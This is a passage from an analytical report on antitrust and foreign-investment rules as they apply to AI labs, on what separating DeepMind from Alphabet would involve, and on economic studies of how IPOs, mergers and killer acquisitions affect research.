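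The FTC can enforce this law, but it did not do so in its staff study of the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. For the study, the agency used its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The staff described the contracts and warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, make it costly for the labs to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The staff did not decide whether any partnership was illegal, so the report did not change any company's ownership.

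Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came closer to a legal decision. It can review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct". This can happen when one gains material influence over the other's policy, which may take much less than half of the shares. It can happen again if that influence becomes de facto control, or if de facto control becomes a majority of the votes. At the time, the target also needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. If a deal met these tests, the CMA considered whether it had a realistic prospect of substantially lessening competition.

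| Deal | Decision | What the CMA found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring the team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter | Cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' share of supply were too small | Outside the CMA's powers |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence | Outside the CMA's powers |
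| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but this had not grown into de facto control | Outside the CMA's powers |

The CMA therefore judged the effect on competition only in the Inflection case, in which Microsoft had not bought the company. In the OpenAI case, it reached its decision more than five years after Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI. The CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public to refer it for a full investigation, so by then it could act only on a further increase in control. During the review, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, which made de facto control harder to show.

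Parliament has since widened the CMA's powers. From January 2025, the CMA could also review a deal if one company had UK turnover above £350 million and a 33% share of supply, and the other had some connection with the UK. Amazon might meet that test because of its large cloud business, but the CMA would still have to show that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

### The antitrust claims in Musk's suit

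Private companies can also bring antitrust cases. In November 2024, Musk and xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of pressing investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals, and of sharing sensitive information through people connected with both companies' boards. To win on the investor claim, they must prove an agreement that unreasonably restrains competition. The board claim relies on a law that bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies.

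In March 2025, the judge refused to block the alleged conduct while the case continued. Newsmax's *Musk Fraud Claims Against OpenAI Out, Trial Still on* (2026) reports that the 2026 trial covered only the charity claims. The antitrust claims therefore remain undecided.

Even if Musk wins, the natural remedy would be an order to stop the conduct. Courts can order divestiture in a private plaintiff's suit, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1990, but they very rarely do. An order about shared directors would change little, because Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024.

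ChatGPT users have separately sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by making the lab use only Microsoft's cloud. A judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. By then, Microsoft had given up its exclusivity in negotiations with OpenAI, a change that loosened the partnership more than any court had.

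### How China separated Manus from Meta

Governments can act much faster against foreign owners. The AI startup Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, after the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in it. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency banned foreign investment in Manus and ordered the companies to withdraw from the deal, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

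It was not clear how China could enforce this against a company registered in Singapore. But in March it had barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving China, which gave it strong leverage over the company. Carl Li, a Chinese lawyer quoted in the same article, thought regulators might now consider who founded a company, where its technology came from and where it did its main research, as well as where it was registered.

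Meta and Manus separated after China's order, even though many of Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's offices and Meta was using the technology in its products. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would be independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). A person briefed on the order had incorrectly described it to the Financial Times as mostly a warning, saying that a completed deal was hard to undo, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

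To comply with the regulators, Manus said it would delete user data created after 29 December 2025, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Deleting data does not remove what Meta's engineers learned about building agents in the months they worked with the start-up, so a government can restore a company's independence more fully than it can take back the company's knowledge.

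The US equivalent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It reviews purchases that give foreigners control of American businesses, and some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee assesses whether a deal threatens national security, and the president can undo a deal years after it closes. In 2019 the committee pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, and the company sold it the next year. Congress can also pass a law aimed at one owner, as it did in 2024 to make ByteDance give up control of TikTok's US business.

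In both countries the government avoids the question of causation on which the DOJ lost. The order against Manus led to a separation in about four months, whereas the DOJ sued Google over search in 2020 and is still in court. But these powers work only against foreign owners, so the United States could not use them to take DeepMind from Alphabet. Britain could treat Alphabet as a foreign owner, but its National Security and Investment Act covers only deals made since November 2020, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

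### What it would take to separate DeepMind from Alphabet

If the DOJ sued in 2027, arguing that Google used DeepMind to protect its search monopoly, it would have to prove several things.

1. Google has a monopoly. This would be hard to prove for AI models, because Google competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The DOJ would rely on search, where Mehta has already found one.
2. Google broke the law in a way that involved DeepMind. Owning a good lab is legal, and so is using its models to improve a search engine. The DOJ would need something like a contract that made phone makers install Gemini and exclude rival assistants.
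3. That conduct contributed significantly to the monopoly. Google dominated search long before Gemini existed. If an expert estimated that Google would lose 5% of the market without DeepMind, the evidence would be weaker than it was for Chrome.
4. Milder remedies would not work. Google is already banned from signing exclusive contracts for the Gemini app, so the DOJ would probably have to show that the ban had failed. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against a maker of shoe machinery, but only after ten years of milder ones had not restored competition.

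The DOJ could instead challenge Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind under the Clayton Act. It would need to show that the purchase had harmed competition or was likely to, but it would not need to prove a monopoly. Its best evidence might be the chatbot that Google reportedly held back before ChatGPT came out, since the purchase may have kept a competing product off the market. Google could reply that DeepMind had little to sell in 2014 and that Hassabis might also have held the chatbot back if DeepMind had stayed independent.

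The FTC's case against Meta is a discouraging precedent. The agency sued under monopoly law to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it ever did. The FTC's appeal will be heard in January 2027.

In the unlikely event that the DOJ persuaded a judge to separate DeepMind from Google, the judge would first have to decide what counts as part of DeepMind, which now includes Google Brain. The order would then have to divide everything the lab shares with Google.

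DeepMind's software runs on Google's TPU chips, so a separated DeepMind would need a supply contract from its first day. If the order guaranteed the lab its current number of chips for five years, and rivals tripled their computing in that time, the lab would fall behind even though Google had obeyed the order. A guarantee that grew with the market would avoid this, but someone would have to settle arguments about prices, new types of chip and who gets chips first in a shortage. The Supreme Court has warned that antitrust courts are unlikely to be good at this kind of daily supervision.

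A model, unlike a factory, can be copied, so the judge could give Google and the new lab each a copy of Gemini's weights and let them develop it separately. Data from Search and YouTube would be harder to share because it includes personal information, and the new lab would also need fresh data every year. The rules on sharing Google's search data could serve as a template, but they have taken over a year to prepare.

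**Patents.** Each company could get a permanent free licence to the patents they both use. Without one, Google could sue its former lab for using methods the lab's own researchers had invented.

**Staff.** A judge cannot make researchers work for the new company. British law would normally transfer London employees' contracts automatically, but the employees could still resign. The order could replace researchers' unvested Alphabet shares with shares in the lab. It could also stop Google from hiring them back for a year or two, though this would limit the researchers' choices.

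**Funding.** Suppose the lab costs $40 billion a year to run and keeps all of Gemini's revenue, which Kan and colleagues put at an annualised $12 billion in mid-2026. If Google paid another $10 billion a year to use Gemini in its products, the lab would still be $18 billion short. An IPO as large as Anthropic's, which raised $81.3 billion, would cover that gap for about four and a half years.

The judge would also have to decide who held the votes in the new lab. In an ordinary spin-off, Alphabet's shareholders would receive shares in the lab in proportion to their existing holdings. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. If the lab copied Alphabet's share classes, Page and Brin would control both companies.

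### Would separation free DeepMind's research or starve it?

The case for separation is that DeepMind could choose its projects without having to serve Google's other businesses, and could get its chips under a contract. The lab's own leaders also saw value in independence and once sought more of it.

The case against separating DeepMind from Alphabet is that few investors would be as patient as Alphabet was with AlphaGo and AlphaFold. A separate lab with an $18 billion annual shortfall would have to convince investors that each project was worth funding. Gemini would probably still get funded, but research with no obvious customer might not. Anthropic's argument about Google's stake is stronger here, because DeepMind would lose its parent's whole budget, while Anthropic stood to lose only one of several investors.

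The danger of running out of money was much greater in 2014 than it is now, when even labs without products can raise billions. But the new DeepMind would have to promise its investors growth, and it might end up with fixed computing bills like Anthropic's. It would gain the power to choose its own projects but have less money for unprofitable ones. Its freedom would depend heavily on the supply contract and the cash it received at the start.

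Separation might also make the lab less careful. An independent DeepMind would need to win customers quickly, and Google might build a second lab to replace it, adding another competitor at the frontier. An antitrust judge would normally count the added competition as a success. The DOJ and Alphabet could agree to safety conditions in a settlement, but a judge ruling after a trial would have to tie the remedy to the harm to competition.

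## Studies of how ownership changes affect research

If a court separated DeepMind from Alphabet, nobody could be sure how this had changed its research, because there would be no DeepMind still owned by Alphabet to compare it with. Economists have tried to get around this problem by studying thousands of companies in other industries. They mostly measure research through patents. The number of patents shows roughly how much a company invents, and the number of later patents citing each one shows roughly how much that invention mattered.

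### Going public

Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably have been less impressive anyway. Comparing the years before and after an IPO would therefore overstate how much listing harms innovation. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew.

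But a company might withdraw because investors doubted its technology, in which case the two groups would differ from the start. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq, a US stock index weighted toward technology companies, during the two months after each filing. Companies are more likely to cancel an IPO when the index falls, but a fall has little to do with how good any one company's researchers are.

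The table illustrates this with invented figures. In it, patents average 10 citations at companies that stay private and 6 at companies that go public.

| | Filed before the market rose | Filed before the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that list | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Companies that stay private | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Average citations per patent | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The table alone is enough to work out the effect of listing. The averages differ by 0.8 citations, and the share of companies that listed differs by 20 percentage points. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 shows that listing reduces the average patent's citations by 4.

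Bernstein found that citations per patent fell by about 40% in the five years after an IPO, while the number of patents did not change. He also checked that the Nasdaq's movements when a company was not deciding whether to list did not predict its later research.

The study covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013), who described an early version for Stanford's business school. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave if their company went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Within five years, almost a third of their patents came from acquisitions, and these patents were better than those the companies produced themselves. SpaceX fits this pattern of acquisitions, since it agreed to buy the maker of Cursor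 in the same quarter as its IPO.

*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a separate study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which similarly found that companies introduced more innovations after going public, but that these were less groundbreaking.

Bernstein considered several explanations. Inventors who get rich from an IPO have less reason to stay, and a company with more capital may focus on selling what it has already invented. Managers may avoid risky projects because they fear for their jobs. He found some support for this last explanation, because research quality fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors.

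That result supports Altman's argument against an early IPO and suggests that the founders' votes at Anthropic might protect its research. But it is weaker evidence than the 40% figure, because companies choose who chairs their board, and the ones that trust their chief executive with both jobs may differ in other ways.

### Joining a larger company

In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) used a similar method to study takeovers. He compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose friendly mergers had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Citations per patent fell by about 60% at the acquired companies relative to the others. Seru found this decline only after mergers with conglomerates, which own several different kinds of business.

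Research suffered most when the conglomerate's headquarters actively moved money between divisions. Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about a new idea than their bosses and have reason to exaggerate its prospects when they might lose their budget.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $2 billion. It is worth $200 million on average, so headquarters should fund it. But suppose three-quarters of the projects that managers describe this way have only a 2% chance of success, which makes them worth $40 million each on average. If headquarters cannot tell the good projects from the bad, the average proposal is worth only $80 million, and headquarters will sensibly reject them all, including the good ones.

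Inventors left at about the same rate whether or not the merger went through, but when it did, the impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half. The buyers seem to have recognised the problem, because they did more research through joint ventures and alliances with other companies. Seru found no difference in financial performance between the two groups, so a conglomerate's shareholders may lose nothing from a merger that makes its research less original.

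*Firm Boundaries Matter* adds that conglomerates with more original research tend to let divisions control their own research budgets. Google DeepMind's history is consistent with this, since AlphaGo and AlphaFold came before researchers had to compete with Gemini for chips. But that competition began only after ChatGPT came out, so the tighter control coincided with the commercial threat.

A merger can also weaken researchers' bargaining power. *Talent-Consolidating Mergers* (He and Xue, 2026) studied about 3,300 mergers between innovative US companies from 2005 to 2017, using census records of individual inventors' jobs and pay. An inventor's earnings normally rise by about 3% after a successful patent. This reward almost disappeared for inventors in specialised fields where a merger left them with far fewer possible employers. At acquired companies, these inventors produced 20% fewer patents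 than colleagues whose job prospects the merger had affected less. The gap was 15% at the acquiring companies.

Mergers between companies with complementary research instead made inventors more productive, especially at the company being bought. He and Xue's results therefore give little reason to worry about a merger that combines different skills in a field with many employers. AI researchers now have many employers to choose from, as Meta's billion-dollar offers showed. If mergers left only two or three frontier labs, researchers would have much less power to demand money or chips.

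Evidence from the wave of US mergers between 1895 and 1904 is more favourable to big companies. According to the abstract of *Factories of Ideas?*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *In defense of Schumpeter* (2025), consolidation increased output at companies that were already innovating by six patents a year, roughly a fourfold rise, and increased breakthroughs about sixfold. There was no venture capital industry to fund start-ups then, so only large companies may have had enough money for a serious laboratory. Frontier labs also need enormous sums, but Anthropic and OpenAI have raised them without a parent company.

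The studies disagree partly because companies choose their merger partners. In *Ideas, Inventors, and Deals*, a survey of this research, Bena adds that innovation includes effort, originality, commercial use and the spread of knowledge, and that a merger can help one of these while hurting another.

### Buying a rival's research to stop it

A buyer may want less research from the company it buys. In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a treatment for infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for the same behaviour in more than 16,000 drug projects.

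Suppose a start-up's new drug would earn $300 million a year, $250 million of it from patients who now take an established company's drug. Finishing the new drug would cost the equivalent of $100 million a year, so the start-up would make $200 million a year by finishing it. If the established company owned the new drug, it would not finish it, because the drug would add only $50 million a year to the company's total sales. The established company would pay up to $250 million a year to keep the new drug off the market, which is more than the start-up could make by selling it. Both companies' owners can therefore profit from a deal that ends the research.

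Cunningham and her colleagues studied whether acquired drugs were more likely to be dropped when the buyer already had a similar product or project. These drugs were 23.4% less likely than other acquired drugs to remain in development after the purchase, though the two groups had followed the same pattern before it. The difference appeared mainly when the buyer had few competitors or many years left on its patent. The economists estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end the project.

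The study also tested more innocent explanations. If buyers wanted the staff, most of the inventors should have moved to the buyer, but only 22% did. If the drugs had already been failing, development should have slowed before the purchase, but it did not. Deals between companies with overlapping drugs also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify US regulators, which is hard to explain unless the buyers wanted to avoid attention.

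A study for the European Commission found the practice less common, though it used a different method. It reviewed 6,315 drug deals from 2014 to 2018, of which 3,193 had enough public information to assess. In 240 of these, the companies had closely competing projects, and 183 of those 240 deals involved or led to the end of at least one project, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*. MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024) reports that 89 deals, about 3% of those with enough information, may have deserved scrutiny by competition authorities.

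Blocking more purchases could reduce research too. *‘Killer Acquisitions’ Reexamined* argues that investors fund many start-ups because a large company might buy them. Cunningham and her colleagues accept that this makes the overall effect on society uncertain.

Technology companies seem to behave differently from drug companies. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) studied more than 1,000 start-ups bought by eight large firms, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. Other companies cited the start-ups' patents more after the purchase. More than half of the start-ups' employees had left within three years, and the increase in citations was larger where fewer stayed, which suggests the people who left took useful knowledge with them. But most of the start-ups had no patents, so the citation results cover only a minority of the deals.

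After an acquisition, a company's products are less likely to survive than its ideas. In *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft discontinued the products of 46 of the 56 AI companies they bought between 2015 and 2021, or 82%, compared with about 61% for their acquisitions in all industries. Bottan and Gautier think buyers of AI companies mainly want technology and staff. AI may not be unusual among software businesses, however. Gautier's *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* cites research that found the technology giants discontinued 80% of the software products they bought.

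Microsoft's deal with Inflection looks more like an attempt to hire the start-up's researchers than to eliminate a competitor, because Microsoft put them to work on its own models. If Inflection was as weak a rival as Britain's competition authority thought, Microsoft also had little reason to pay just to stop it from competing.

### Comparing structure with conduct at AI companies

Lawyers and social scientists have begun to study AI companies directly. The law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study published in November 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity. Because their legal forms differ and OpenAI's has changed twice, she could compare the companies with one another, and OpenAI with its earlier forms.

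Lévesque concluded that legal structure alone does not keep the companies to their missions. In her view, they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because they need so much capital.

Plenty of evidence supports her. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic replaced its commitment to stop development with plans it can change. But "any" is too strong, because Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use despite serious consequences, and OpenAI's safety committee has asked for models to be delayed.

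Even if every company gave way to financial pressure, their structures may still have had an effect. Suppose three labs each test new models for eight months, then shorten testing under pressure from competitors. The ordinary company cuts it to two months, the company under a nonprofit to three, and the company with a trust to four. All three have put money ahead of caution, but two of the structures may have preserved a month or two of testing. With only three companies, nobody can tell whether the structures or the people running the labs made the difference.

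Lévesque's negative conclusion is more convincing in one respect because founders choose their lab's structure. Founders who care about safety are more likely to set up a trust, so a lab with a trust should look more careful even if the trust does nothing. If it looks no more careful than other labs, the trust has probably not helped much. But Google could pay for its research from search profits, while Anthropic had to find investors, and that extra pressure could hide a real benefit of Anthropic's structure.

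Lévesque's summary of the study, *Coming Soon* (2026), predicts that going public will further weaken the labs' incentives to put their missions first. Going public would also give outsiders new tools, including shareholder activism and the duties that securities law places on listed companies. Activism looks like the weaker tool for these three labs, because founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and most of the general vote at Anthropic, and OpenAI has not listed.

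Under securities law, a listed lab that tells investors it tests every model for dangerous abilities could face lawsuits or penalties if it knowingly skips the tests, regardless of shareholder votes. But the law protects investors from false statements and does not require the tests themselves, so a lab's lawyers might have it promise less.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains the same problem with a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They predict an "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal rules wear down a company's social mission. The article treats Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 as a sign of this drift, since Microsoft and the staff prevailed over the nonprofit's board. It also questions whether AI companies were right to respond by weakening shareholders. The pressure on OpenAI came from Microsoft,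 as a supplier, and from employees, and taking votes away from shareholders would not have stopped either.

Research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) has shown more about how they raise money than about how they behave. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in 2021 that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to fund young PBCs. Anthropic's experience with investors is consistent with that finding. But if investors expect a PBC to act much like any other company, their willingness to buy its shares may be a sign that the legal form has little effect.

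Other researchers have studied industry's influence on AI as a whole. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos had earlier found that companies' AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than universities' papers and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. This suggests that corporate ownership of any kind narrows research, though companies may also attract researchers who already prefer those methods. The finding cannot show whether a trust or a nonprofit parent would make a difference.

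### How well the results fit frontier labs

The percentages from the patent studies do not apply to frontier labs. These labs keep many of their best methods secret, so patent counts would miss those methods. If a lab stopped patenting after a takeover but kept inventing, an economist using Seru's method would wrongly conclude that its research had collapsed.

Bernstein's main result might be reversed at a frontier lab. For many of the companies he studied, new capital made it easier to sell existing inventions. A frontier lab spends much of its capital on chips for experiments and training, so an IPO could make its research more ambitious. Anthropic also had large outside investors and billions of dollars in sales before it listed, so listing changed less than it would at a young company with one promising invention.

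His findings on departures are more relevant, because AI researchers also receive shares and can leave once they have sold them. An IPO could still have a smaller effect at a lab like OpenAI, whose employees have already sold billions of dollars of shares privately.

Seru's explanation applies to Google DeepMind better than his 60% figure does. Google's managers have to divide scarce chips between Gemini, whose results they can compare with rivals' results every few months, and unusual ideas that only a few researchers understand. The same problem can arise in an independent lab once it has several large teams, so a spin-off would reduce it only if the new lab gave its researchers more control over their computing.

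The reasoning behind killer acquisitions also applies when a lab's products compete with its owner's existing business. Google had less to gain from an early chatbot than a start-up did, because some of the chatbot's users would have stopped using its search engine. But Cunningham and her colleagues found that competition weakens the motive to shut a project down. Now that people can switch to ChatGPT or Claude, Google would lose those users' searches even if it shut Gemini down.

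None of the patent studies measured safety. Citations would fall if a lab became less original, whether that meant avoiding a dangerous new training method or cutting research on understanding its models because no customer would pay for it.

Altman decided that OpenAI would wait to go public, partly for reasons of safety, so any difference between OpenAI and Anthropic after Anthropic's IPO could come from the views behind that decision rather than from the IPO. To repeat Bernstein's study with frontier labs, economists would do better to compare Anthropic with a lab that had to cancel its IPO because the stock market crashed. They would also need the labs' internal records of how they divided their chips between products, exploratory research and safety work, before and after the date of the planned listing.
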